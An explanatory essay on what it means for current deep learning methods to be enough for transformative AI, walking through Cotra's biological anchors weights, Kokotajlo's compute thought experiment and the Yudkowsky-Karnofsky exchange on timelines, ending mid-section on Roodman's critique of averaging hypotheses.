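# The probability that current deep learning methods are enough for transformative AI

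## What it means to say that current methods are enough

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. For more than a decade, most progress in AI has come from deep learning run on ever more computing power. If that approach leads all the way to TAI, forecasters can estimate when TAI will arrive by extrapolating trends in computing power, spending and efficiency to the required level. If it does not, someone has to find a missing idea, and trends in computing are little help in predicting when that will happen. Forecasters who are unsure can assign a probability to the approach being enough, called the sufficiency probability, or p.

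People who state a value for p often mean different things by it. Some of the difference comes from how they define transformative AI and current methods, and much of it comes from what they mean by "enough".

### The terms

The usual definition of TAI comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known TAI forecast. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), she described TAI as software with as much impact as the industrial or agricultural revolution. It would make growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Open Philanthropy deliberately defined TAI by its effects, so that nobody has to settle whether it will be one program or many, or whether it can love. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* focuses more specifically on AI that can automate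 essentially all the human work that goes into speeding up science and technology.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, regardless of its effect on the economy. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 and Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026). They propose scoring AI systems on ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead compares AI with a well-educated adult.

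The choice of target affects p. Cotra thinks that a virtual worker who did remote jobs about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as a person would be enough for TAI, but that a system with some gaps might be enough too. On that view, TAI is slightly easier to reach than AGI, so any given set of methods is at least as likely to produce TAI as AGI.

Deep learning uses neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers start with random values, show the network an example, measure its error, and adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure is called gradient descent, and repeating it over many examples is called training. "Deep" refers to the network's many layers. Karnofsky gives the example of a program that tells dogs from cats. Step-by-step instructions for this are hard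 to write, but a network can learn to do it from a million labelled photographs. Training requires computation, which researchers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

Scaling means enlarging the network, the data and the computation. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the prediction error of language models, networks that learn to continue text, fell along a smooth curve as all three grew, over a roughly millionfold range. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites this finding and an estimate that computation in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024.

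Algorithms also improve, so the same result takes less computation. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes Cotra's distinction between two kinds of improvement. Incremental progress is the steady gain from refining network designs and training procedures. "Breakthrough" progress takes a task from impossible, or astronomically expensive, to broadly feasible. Forecasters usually include incremental progress in "effective compute", which is computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Alexander reports figures from the research group Epoch AI that put growth in computation at 3.6-fold a year and growth in efficiency at threefold, so effective compute grows nearly elevenfold a year.

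Scaling and better algorithms are harder to separate than that multiplication suggests. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from MIT FutureTech, found that most of the innovations it tested gave small gains, less than tenfold combined. It also found that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefit grows as training runs get larger. Some of the progress that seems to come from better algorithms may therefore be a result of scale.

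### Three claims in the same words

"Current methods are enough for TAI" can express any of these:

- (a) The possibility claim: there is some amount of computation, however large, with which today's methods would produce TAI.
- (b) The affordability claim: somebody will be able to pay for that amount by a stated date.
- (c) The route claim: the first TAI will in fact come from today's methods.

One person can hold 90% on possibility, 60% on affordability by 2050 and 75% on the route. Suppose she imagines a hundred equally likely futures and sorts them like this:

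| Number of futures | Would today's methods work at some scale? | Affordable by 2050? | What produces the first TAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Yes | Yes | Today's methods |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | A new idea that arrives sooner |
| 20 | Yes | No, only later | Today's methods |
| 10 | Yes | No, later or never | A new idea, or nothing does |
| 10 | No | No | A new idea, or nothing does |

Today's methods would work in 90 of the futures, become affordable by 2050 in 60, and produce the first TAI in 55 + 20 = 75. The route claim can be more probable than the affordability claim because only affordability has a deadline. It can never be more probable than the possibility claim, since nobody can build TAI with methods that do not work. But it can be much less probable, because someone might be certain that brute force would eventually succeed and just as certain that a cheaper idea will turn up first.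 Cotra leans slightly in this direction for the far future. According to *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's guide to her forecast, she expects her model to underestimate the chance of TAI at long range, because by then the field will probably have found paths other than scaling up the algorithms of 2020.

It is useful to keep these claims apart because different evidence bears on each. Google DeepMind's researchers base their safety plan on the assumption that the current paradigm continues, and they consider two ways this assumption could fail. Progress might "hit a wall" before AI is capable of severe harm, or developers might abandon the paradigm for a better one. They argue against the first possibility by pointing to trends in computation, data and efficiency, which have driven past gains and can plausibly keep growing at historical rates until 2030. Their arguments against the second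 are mostly economic. Companies have already spent money on chips and data centres that suit deep learning, a labour force has trained for it, and while it keeps delivering there is little reason to fund slow and risky alternatives. They concede that a cheaper paradigm would become more valuable as the largest training runs get more expensive. The economic arguments support the claim that developers will keep using deep learning, but they are not evidence about whether it can reach TAI.

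Some published estimates do not fit under a single claim. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) gives about a 90% probability that the algorithms and network designs of 2020 could produce transformative AI with some amount of computation up to its highest estimate. That estimate represents all the computation that animal nervous systems performed over evolution. Its median is near 10^41 FLOP, about eighteen orders of magnitude more than OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3. The 90% is therefore a probability for the possibility claim with a limit on computation. The remaining 10% includes both cases in which training would fail with any amount of computation and cases in which it would succeed only above the limit. In the latter cases, the possibility claim is strictly true but has no practical use.

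### What "scaling up 2020 algorithms" covers

Two specialists can easily misunderstand each other about what this claim means, as happened in a 2022 online discussion of Gato, a single network that DeepMind had trained on many different tasks. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that he trusted Cotra's approach more than Open Philanthropy seemed to, because he was readier to say that one could literally scale up the algorithms of 2020 and get TAI without any fundamental advance. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had also worked through Cotra's numbers, was surprised and asked whether Shah now expected TAI sooner than she did. Shah replied that he did not remember this as a major difference between himself and Cotra, and that his own median date for TAI was perhaps 2045.

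Kokotajlo and Shah interpreted the word "could" differently. Kokotajlo took it to mean an amount of computation that people might conceivably pay for, and he drew the line about twelve orders of magnitude above the training runs of 2020. Much of what lay beyond that line looked to him like a search for new algorithms, and it seemed odd to him to say that anyone "could" do it. Shah had no such limit in mind. He meant that there is "some obscene amount of compute" with which 2020 algorithms would yield TAI, once somebody had done the engineering and collected the data. By engineering he meant work "more like hyperparameter tuning and less like inventing Transformers". Hyperparameters are the settings of a training run, such as how much each step changes the parameters. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design used in modern language models.

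Shah judged whether a method counted as scaling up 2020 algorithms by its procedure, regardless of how much compute it needed. When Kokotajlo asked about re-running evolution, Shah said it would count if the simulated creatures had neural networks for brains and gradient descent updated those networks. It would not count if the program made random changes to a long DNA-like string that specifies how to build a brain, and kept the changes that helped.

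According to Kokotajlo, Cotra's forecast put 50% on TAI needing less than his twelve orders of magnitude of extra compute, and about 90% on it needing no more than the evolutionary estimate. The same forecast would therefore give a p of 50% on Kokotajlo's understanding of "enough" and as much as 90% on Shah's, without any disagreement about AI.

Shah's version also assumes that developers will have whatever data they need, though he added "who knows what that is". Karnofsky gives this as one reason the whole approach could be too optimistic, since it may be prohibitively difficult to arrange training so that an AI gets a huge number of tries at a task like scientific research. A person could agree with Shah about the algorithms but reject the affordability claim because they doubt the data will ever exist, even if computation were nearly free.

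### How large a change makes a new paradigm

Shah drew the line just below the transformer, so an invention of that size would count as new. Others draw it elsewhere. In another 2026 essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander arranges the history of language models as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained with human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. He then asks how far back the common ancestor of today's language models and the first AGI lies.

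A change might replace the transformer with a different design but still leave a language model. It might go beyond language models, to deep networks that learn mainly from something other than text. Or it might go beyond deep learning. According to Alexander, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may well be a deep learning system but not a language model. He could therefore consistently give a very low probability that language models are enough and a high probability that deep learning is. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else.

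Widening the category raises p, because each wider category contains the narrower ones. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to the first AGI being a transformer language model, 15% to a language model of some other design, 25% to another sort of deep network and 20% to something outside deep learning. Her p on the route claim is 40%, 55% or 80%, depending only on how widely the question defines current methods. Google DeepMind's researchers define the current paradigm very widely, as any set of techniques that relies on more computation and data, on learning and search to exploit them, and on algorithmic innovation to make both more efficient. This definition would easily include LeCun's future AGI. The researchers' examples of something outside it are systems that hardly learn at all and the uploading of human minds.

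Even with the line fixed, some cases are hard to classify. A commenter on the online post *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI* thought that fully automating AI research would probably take qualitatively different components, but that finding them might not look like much more of a breakthrough than putting a language model inside an agent loop, where it acts, sees the result and acts again. Alexander finds the reasoning models of 2024 similarly hard to classify. He sees a kink in the trend of how long a task AI can complete, but does not think it reflects the paradigm-breaking insight that critics of Cotra's forecast had predicted.

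The set of current methods also grows with time. In 2026 it includes having models reason at length before they answer, which it did not in 2020. Two estimates from different years can differ for this reason alone, so an estimate should state which year's methods it covers.

### The two-branch formula

Once the meaning of p is settled, it enters a forecast in a simple way. Let F(t) be the probability that TAI has arrived by year t. Divide the possibilities into two branches, one in which current methods suffice and one in which they do not, and weight each branch by its probability:

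F(t) = p · F_suffices(t) + (1 − p) · F_new(t)

Here F_suffices(t) is the probability that TAI arrives by year t if current methods are enough, and F_new(t) is the same probability if TAI needs a new paradigm. Statisticians call such a weighted sum a mixture distribution. Neither probability has to reach 1, since TAI may never arrive. Cotra, for instance, assumed no TAI this century in the remaining 10% of her probability, which amounts to setting F_new to zero until 2100.

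The formula follows from probability theory for any division of possible futures into two non-overlapping cases, but p, F_suffices and F_new must all use the same division. If p is the possibility claim, F_suffices must include futures in which today's methods would have worked but a new idea produced transformative AI first. If p is the route claim, those futures belong in F_new. Using the affordability claim as p risks double counting, because that claim already includes a date. A forecaster who uses her 60% for "affordable by 2050" as p, then multiplies it by a curve that also allows for the wait until the computation is affordable, has counted the same delay twice.

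Defining "current methods" more broadly should not by itself bring TAI any closer. If the term grows from transformers to all of deep learning, p rises, but F_suffices has to rise more slowly because it now includes futures in which TAI must wait for someone to invent a successor to the transformer.

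## The weights in the biological anchors model

Cotra's 2020 report was the first detailed forecast to take p as an explicit input. She estimated how much computation it would take to train TAI, and then when somebody would be able to afford that much. The probability appears in Part 3, where she divides 100% among six hypotheses about the computation required and a seventh possibility, that the requirement is higher than any of the six predicts.

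### The question she asked

In the biological anchors model, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the network designs and algorithms of 2020. She defined a transformative model as a single trained network that would have the impact of TAI once people ran many copies of it. She imagined researchers suddenly being given the computation and having roughly two to five years to work out how to use it. She told Filan that the single model was a proxy. A collection of specialised models might transform the economy before any one model could, and a shortage of training data or environments might delay TAI after the computation became affordable.

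In the 1990s, Ray Kurzweil and others had already based forecasts on the human brain. They estimated its computing power and predicted that human-level AI would arrive when a computer of that power became cheap, usually between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had underestimated the cost of the software. A computer that could run a brain-sized program is little use until someone finds the program, which in deep learning is done by training.

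Ajeya Cotra's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP per second, came from her colleague Joe Carlsmith. It rests on the idea that each synapse, or connection between neurons, fires about once a second, and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. She raised this to 10^16 for a transformative model. She added a couple of orders of magnitude because engineered products tend to be less efficient than natural ones, as cameras are compared with eyes, then subtracted one because a model could lack some human abilities and still be transformative.

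For the hypotheses that involve training a large network, Cotra turned this figure into a total for training with a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K · P^α

F is the computation the model performs per second of activity at human speed. P is the number of parameters, which Cotra put at about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. K · P^α is the number of data points needed to set those parameters, which she extrapolated from existing networks. In one worked example K is 1,700 and α is 0.8, so a network with twice as many parameters needs about 1.7 times as much data. H is the horizon length, the term in the formula she was least sure of.

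### Horizon length

The horizon length, H, is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it has done well, which is in effect the length of one data point. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, so its horizon is about a second or less. Cotra's other examples, in her interview with Filan, were a ten-minute game of StarCraft that ends in a win or a loss, and an hour spent on a maths problem before checking the answer. For an animal under natural selection, the horizon is the years it takes to reproduce or fail to. Since H multiplies everything else in the formula, lengthening the horizon from one second to one year means training takes about 30 million times as much compute.

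Cotra expected short horizons to be enough for much ordinary work, such as customer service and routine programming. Because networks learn so slowly, she doubted that short horizons would be enough for TAI. A person would need about 3,000 years to read the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, trained for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while professional players need only a few. She argued that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person, and that decades of work on gradient descent had not brought it close to that efficiency.

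The likely way around this was meta-learning, in which gradient descent finds a network that contains a better learning procedure of its own. Natural selection seems to have produced fast-learning animals in a similar way, with one round of feedback per generation. Cotra therefore took months or years as the default horizon for meta-learning, though she listed several ways in which researchers might shorten it. They can reward behaviour that is likely to help later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. They can also break long reasoning into short steps and train a network on those. And a model may not need to master the longest-range skills. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

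In practice, training would mix skills that take different lengths of time, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. Suppose that some fraction of the training data goes to skills that play out in a second, the same fraction of what remains goes to skills ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. Cotra calculated that the average horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. She leaned towards long horizons when she began and ended up very uncertain. Among the people she had talked to, different intuitions about horizon length were an important source of disagreement about when TAI would arrive.

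She dealt with the uncertainty by dividing the possibilities into three ranges and treating each as a separate hypothesis: short (one second to 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to about twelve days) and long (up to 32 years, with a median of about one year).

### The hypotheses and their weights

The other three hypotheses start from different biological quantities. Cotra assigned the seven weights as follows. The last column gives the running total, from the hypothesis that requires the least compute to the one that requires the most.

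| Hypothesis | What sets the computation required | Median FLOP | Weight | This or cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, plus a margin | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A network that runs on ten times the brain's computation, with short data points | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | The same running computation, but only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and data points lasting years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
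| Medium-horizon network | As for the short-horizon network, with medium data points | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long-horizon network | As for the short-horizon network, with long data points | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | The computation performed by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis predicts | – | 10% | 100% |

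Each median comes from a wide distribution, and the combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The 80% is the total weight on the long-horizon hypothesis and those with lower medians. It is not the probability that 10^38 FLOP would be enough, since half of the long-horizon distribution lies above that figure. Cotra also interpreted the hypotheses broadly, so a training run of about 10^41 FLOP would count in favour of the evolution hypothesis even if it did not resemble evolution.

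Cotra started with the hypothesis that requires the most computation, which is based on evolution. She supposed that our ancestors were, on average, tiny animals like nematode worms, with about 10^21 alive at a time and each nervous system performing about 10^4 FLOP per second. That makes 10^25 FLOP per second, or about 10^41 FLOP over roughly 10^16 seconds. She gave 90% probability to this amount or less being enough, mainly because machine learning had already matched some of evolution's products with a tiny fraction of the computation. On these figures, AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than a single second of evolution. If researchers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Evolution was also obviously inefficient. An animal population's size depends on how many its environment can feed,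 which is probably far more than an efficient search for intelligence would need, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. Cotra added that few experts had considered a training run almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anything affordable, so they could be very pessimistic about machine learning without disagreeing with her. This last point answers an objection, but it gives no reason to think that such a run would work.

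Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to "none". She thought someone could defend a figure of about 25%. She did not see how anyone could defend 50% or more, but allowed that she might be missing relevant arguments. These figures assume that the necessary data and training environments are available, so the 10% does not include the chance of a data shortage.

Cotra next gave 80% to the long-horizon hypothesis or one that needs less compute. She regarded the long-horizon network as a "naive default" that erred on the conservative side. It would be somewhat larger than the brain, resemble existing designs, need data in line with existing trends, and be trained without tricks that shorten the horizon. Even this could underestimate the compute needed, because gradient descent might get stuck among too many bad solutions to find a transformative network, or because the estimates of model size and data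 might be too low by many orders of magnitude. Cotra saw no strong reason to be confident of either. Simple versions of gradient descent had already produced useful language models, and networks might have failed to learn new skills quickly because they were too small. On her assumptions, the networks of 2020 should have been only somewhat more capable than bees and a good deal less capable than mice, which did not seem obviously wrong to her.

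Cotra accepted much more room for disagreement about whether TAI would be possible with anything close to the computation needed to train a long-horizon network than about whether it would be possible with the computation of evolution. She could see how someone might give the first a probability of one third instead of 80%, but not much less. Someone who took the most pessimistic value she considered defensible on both questions would put 33% on the long-horizon hypothesis or those requiring less computation, 42% on evolution, and 25% on "none".

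Most of the 80% went to the four hypotheses that require the least training compute. The medium-horizon network got the largest weight, 30%. Cotra found it quite plausible that, if the default horizon for meta-learning is several months, researchers' tricks could shorten it by a factor of a few hundred, to hours or days. Shortening it to seconds or minutes would take another factor of a thousand or so. She still gave the short-horizon network 20%, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the training compute.

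The genome hypothesis starts from the fact that evolution searched through genomes rather than directly through all possible brains. A genome holds only about 750 million bytes and specifies how to grow a brain. If researchers could search the same way, they would have far fewer parameters to set. But Cotra doubted that anyone could quickly design such a compact network. She also considered mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. She estimated that if data requirements followed the usual trend, training a network somewhat smaller than a mouse brain to learn new video games, with a horizon of an hour, would cost about $200 million, so it was unsurprising that nobody had done it. If the size of the genome set the data requirements, it would cost a little over $2 million. Researchers had tried to build networks that learn this way and had not succeeded, which counted against the hypothesis.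 She still gave the hypothesis a weight of 10% because the genome might indicate how much of an ordinary network's training has to consist of long data points.

For the lifetime hypothesis, Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to get 10^24 FLOP. She then added three orders of magnitude, partly because babies may be born with useful knowledge and partly because existing networks already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. Even with this margin, she thought the hypothesis too optimistic. GPT-3 had been trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that uses language. She had heard arguments that learning to be a human would be different, because a good sequence of lessons would eventually let the model take over its own learning, but she told Filan she did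 not believe them. She gave the hypothesis a weight of 5%.

These four weights add up to 65%. Cotra did not estimate the other two separately. The long-horizon network gets the 15% between 65% and 80%, and evolution gets the 10% between 80% and 90%.

### Computation that was already affordable

When setting the weights for the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, Cotra also took into account a problem with both: part of each distribution falls on amounts of computation that companies could already buy. AlphaStar's training run had used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if a run of that size could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have trained one already, or at least AI would have been making far more money.

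She therefore truncated the distributions, setting the probability of needing less than 10^23 FLOP to zero and making no adjustment above 10^27. Between these points, the reduction shrank steadily with each order of magnitude, so 10^25 FLOP kept about half its original probability. She then rescaled each distribution so that it added up to 100% again. This moved the lifetime anchor's median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

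A hypothesis that placed a lot of probability on amounts of compute now ruled out should lose credibility, even though its remaining distribution is rescaled to total 100%. The truncation removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, about 10% of the short-horizon distribution and less than 5% of each of the others. Cotra allowed for these losses by judgement when she chose the weights, so the 5% on the lifetime hypothesis and the 20% on the short-horizon hypothesis already include them. She seems to have reduced the lifetime hypothesis's weight by more than the 30% loss would require, since she later describes the argument as counting against it by almost a factor of two.

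Cotra told Filan that she had trouble believing TAI could cost a million dollars without anyone having built it. At $30 billion she was indifferent, because companies might well not have taken the risk. People who expected TAI within about five years complained that the penalty came close to ruling out their view in advance, and she agreed that it did to some extent. She thought her dates would have been at least five years earlier, and perhaps ten, if she had put little trust in markets and expected TAI to come suddenly, without years of increasingly profitable AI beforehand.

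### What happens in the "none" case

Cotra's chart of the combined distribution includes a seventh hump for "none". It is a placeholder, because she had no way of estimating how much more than evolution's computation TAI might need. Without it, her plotting software would have stretched the other six humps to fill the whole 100%. Its position doesn't affect the forecast. To calculate the dates, she assumed that "none" means no TAI this century, which she called "somewhat conservative".

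Taken literally, this would mean that no new idea could lead to transformative AI before 2100 in the "none" case. The finished calculation allows slightly more for new ideas, because Cotra distinguished incremental progress from breakthroughs in Part 4. Incremental progress reduces the computation needed under each of the six hypotheses. She assumed that this requirement would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the hypothesis, until it reached a limit two to five orders of magnitude below the 2020 level. She represented breakthroughs by reducing the weight on "none".

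As she described the procedure to Filan, the weight on "none" starts at 10% and falls gradually to 3% in 2100, and the other six hypotheses share the seven percentage points in proportion to their existing weights. The weight on the medium-horizon network, for example, rises from 30% to a little over 32%. "None" still contributes nothing to the probability of TAI in any given year, but because some of its weight moves to the other hypotheses, F_new in the two-branch formula is not quite zero this century.

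The gradual decline in the weight on "none" affects only the far end of the forecast. When Filan asked what would happen if "none" stayed at 10%, Cotra tried it in her spreadsheet during the interview. The probability of TAI by 2100 was 70%, compared with "more like 80%" under her usual setting, and the curve looked oddly flat after 2080. These figures must be rough, since moving seven points out of "none" can add at most seven points to the total; 72% and 78% would fit. Removing incremental progress made a larger difference, reducing the probability for 2100 to 60% and the probability for 2036 from about 20% to 12%.

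Cotra did not model breakthroughs that would raise the probability of hypotheses that require less computation. She gave the example of a 5% chance in 2020 that researchers know how to train a model on a human lifetime's worth of computation, rising to 50% by 2080. Including such changes would have meant making up how every weight changes over time, and she did not think they were very important. She believed that breakthroughs might bring TAI sooner, but that TAI did not depend on them. She told Filan that the approach is useful only to people who believe that some amount of computation within the biological range would be enough. For someone who gives that only a 10% chance, the model would cap the probability of TAI this century at 10%.

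### What twelve more orders of magnitude would buy

Kokotajlo's line, twelve orders of magnitude above the training runs of 2020, comes from a thought experiment in his *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). He imagined that all computers became a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. Projects that used 10^23 FLOP, such as AlphaStar, could then have used 10^35. He asked what researchers would have built over the next five years, and how likely it is that this would have included TAI by the end of 2020.

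Kokotajlo answered 90%, whereas Cotra's distribution implies about 50%. He said he would have answered 99% based only on his own reasoning, but he wanted to allow for unknown difficulties and other people's judgement.

He argued by listing five projects that the extra computation would make possible. One was a version of AlphaStar the size of a human brain. Training it on all 30,000 games in the Steam online store, with as much practice at each as AlphaStar had at StarCraft, would use a tenth of the budget, leaving the rest for predicting text and video and talking with billions of people. Another was a successor to GPT-3 with 10^17 parameters. Its users would link many copies together, with some breaking a task into parts and others carrying out the parts, and would keep the arrangements that worked best over thousands of rounds of selection.

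The third project would re-run evolution in a simulated world. Cotra estimated that this would take 10^41 FLOP, a million times the budget. Kokotajlo thought that experimenters might make up the difference by starting with large-brained land animals and breeding them for intelligence, much as people bred dogs far faster than wolves evolved. The fourth would apply automated search to engineering, testing thousands of variations on a design in detailed simulations. The fifth would simulate a scanned human brain at about 10^17 FLOP per second, randomly fill in whatever the scan missed, and try billions of variations until one began to learn.

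Kokotajlo could not think of a plausible world in which all five projects failed. This supports confidence only to the extent that the projects could fail independently, and they share some weak points. For example, the first two both depend on skills carrying over from training to unfamiliar work, and he suggested using copies of the game-playing system to improve the engineering searches. He called the argument subjective and "hand-wavy", but thought it worth making because the probability at 10^35 FLOP affected the final dates much more than his minor objections to the report did. He estimated that someone who put that probability at 80% instead of 50% should expect TAI around 2040 instead of 2050.

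### From computation to dates

To turn her distribution into dates, Cotra needed to know how much computation the largest training run could use in each future year. She told Filan that hardware had improved by about twelve orders of magnitude over the previous 75 years, and she guessed that it would improve by about six more over the next 80. She forecast that spending on the largest training run would grow from about $1 billion to 1% of GDP, or roughly a trillion dollars, by about 2050. Dividing each year's budget by that year's price of computation gives the amount of computation a developer could afford. The probability of TAI by that year is the share of the distribution, adjusted for algorithmic progress, that lies below this amount.

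Cotra says in a passage of Part 4, quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that algorithmic progress was the input she had studied least. She forecast a single value per year for each of the three inputs, so the uncertainty in the final dates comes almost entirely from the weights and the distributions behind them.

Cotra called the weights the "most subjective and fraught part" of the exercise when she spoke to Filan. As a check, she had tried weighting all six hypotheses equally, and using only the three neural network hypotheses, also weighted equally. The median hardly moved in either case. Weighting all six equally changed the probability of TAI within five or ten years considerably, because it gives the lifetime hypothesis more weight. She said she trusted the median more than any other output, although the chance of TAI arriving early mattered more to Open Philanthropy's decisions.

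With Cotra's own weights, the model gives a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an earlier essay by Alexander. Only about three percentage points of the remaining 20% or so come from the possibility that none of the six hypotheses is right. The rest covers cases where one of them is right but the computation is still too expensive in 2100. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's inputs with those of forecasters in a tournament, reports that the model gives about 46% by 2050. Cotra rounded the model's median of 2052 to 2050 and gave that as her own median.

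## Objections to the biological anchors weights and how they have fared

Cotra's best-known critic, Eliezer Yudkowsky, said little about the individual weights because he thought the whole calculation was useless for predicting when AGI will arrive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he writes an imaginary argument between himself and forecasters from three decades, ending with Open Philanthropy.

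### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks the date of AGI depends on how much computing power the world has, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these, and they can't predict the date reliably without knowing both of the others.

Yudkowsky's main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second and predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match it. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but AGI did not follow. Yudkowsky compares this kind of reasoning to predicting that AGI will appear once computers can draw 20 watts, roughly the power the brain uses. Nobody expects that, because machines and bodies use energy so differently, and he expects AGI and brains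 to use computation just as differently.

Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's estimate of the computation required would prove too high. He suggested that in 1960, the least computation-intensive way to get AGI out of an unlimited computer might have been to re-run evolution, at about 10^43 operations. Gradient descent cut roughly ten orders of magnitude from that, and later discoveries should cut more. Researchers look for methods that need less computation, and three decades is long enough for an active field to change its methods. If AGI came in 2040, it would therefore come "via some route that you don't know how to take". If it came in 2025, it might come from methods that some researchers already knew, but then a median of 2050 would have been wrong anyway.

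Yudkowsky doubted the possibility claim too. If someone enlarged the exact GPT design to the size Cotra calculated for a human brain, he expected its error to level off not far beyond GPT-3. This doubt is in tension with his view that her dates were too late, because if scaling does not work, her calculation sets no upper limit on the computation required, and TAI could just as well come later. The imaginary Open Philanthropy raises this point in the dialogue, and Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" to it. He replies that the calculation provides very little information about dates, and that he has separate reasons for thinking the dates are too late. In the two-branch formula, he combined a low p with an F_new that rises early, while Cotra combined a high p with an F_new close to zero.

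Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three and a half years. Yudkowsky applied that rate to past systems and did not believe what it implied. A network built only with techniques from before the transformer would match GPT-2 with about twice the computation, and the techniques of 2006 would play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

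Later measurements support him on the transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares it with the LSTM, an older network design for text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. At the amounts of computation in use in 2017, the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold. That is far more than twofold, and no single multiplier describes it because it grows with scale. But the advantage is still finite, so a forecaster could include it in effective compute by assuming faster progress. The Go example is harder to include this way, because deeper networks did not train in 2006 and it is therefore doubtful that any multiple of AlphaGo's computation would have been enough.

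One commenter on the essay defended forecasting from computation even when AI methods change. The commenter argued that forecasters who model the inputs to progress should give most attention to the input that has changed most, and computation has grown by many orders of magnitude while human effort on AI has grown by only a few.

### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Cotra had never assumed TAI would come from brute scaling. He quoted her argument that, by the time developers can afford the route she describes, somebody may well have taken it or a cheaper one. A cheaper new paradigm can only bring the date forward, so her dates are a soft upper bound. But Cotra did not treat them as purely conservative, because robustness testing, regulation or a lack of data could cause delays.

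Karnofsky thought TAI would almost certainly not come from one enormous training run. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he describes narrow systems spreading through the economy, attracting money and data, and gradually becoming broader. He used Cotra's figures to set limits on what he could reasonably believe, and arrived at a probability of TAI of at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. He felt he would be mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived by 2060, which he would normally translate into 60–65%, but he lowered this to 50% because he thought the burden of proof lay with people predicting TAI. The limits are loose, since he could sympathise with anyone between 25% and 75%.

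They also depend on today's methods working at some scale, which Yudkowsky denied. He had called the assumption tentative and probably false, while Karnofsky called a slightly modified version of it "tentative and probably true". Karnofsky did not expect the exact GPT design to produce TAI, but he thought that "something not too far off would be a strong contender". Much of their disagreement is therefore about p, and neither offered a way to measure it.

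They also disagreed about how soon deep learning might be replaced. Karnofsky saw no reason to be confident that a new paradigm would dominate by 2040, because deep learning had produced most breakthroughs for nearly a decade and neural networks had been a leading contender throughout the history of AI. He suggested that methods may have changed more often before 2012 because less was working.

Commenters on the reply discussed the 10% weight on "none". One thought that Cotra's report neglected the difficulty of finding suitable data and training environments. Another answered that the 10% already included about five points for this, and that anyone who disagreed could raise it to 25% in her spreadsheet. The second commenter misread the weights, which assume that the data exist. Someone worried about data needs to lower the resulting probability further, even if they agree with Cotra about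 "none".

### Whether to average rival hypotheses

David Roodman, an economist who reviewed a draft of the report in April 2020, objected that Cotra combined her hypotheses by taking a weighted average of their probability distributions, which he thought threw information away. The hypotheses contradict one another, but each estimates the same quantity, the computation that TAI requires. The standard way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their distributions point by point and rescale the result to total 100%. This favours values that are reasonably likely on every measurement.

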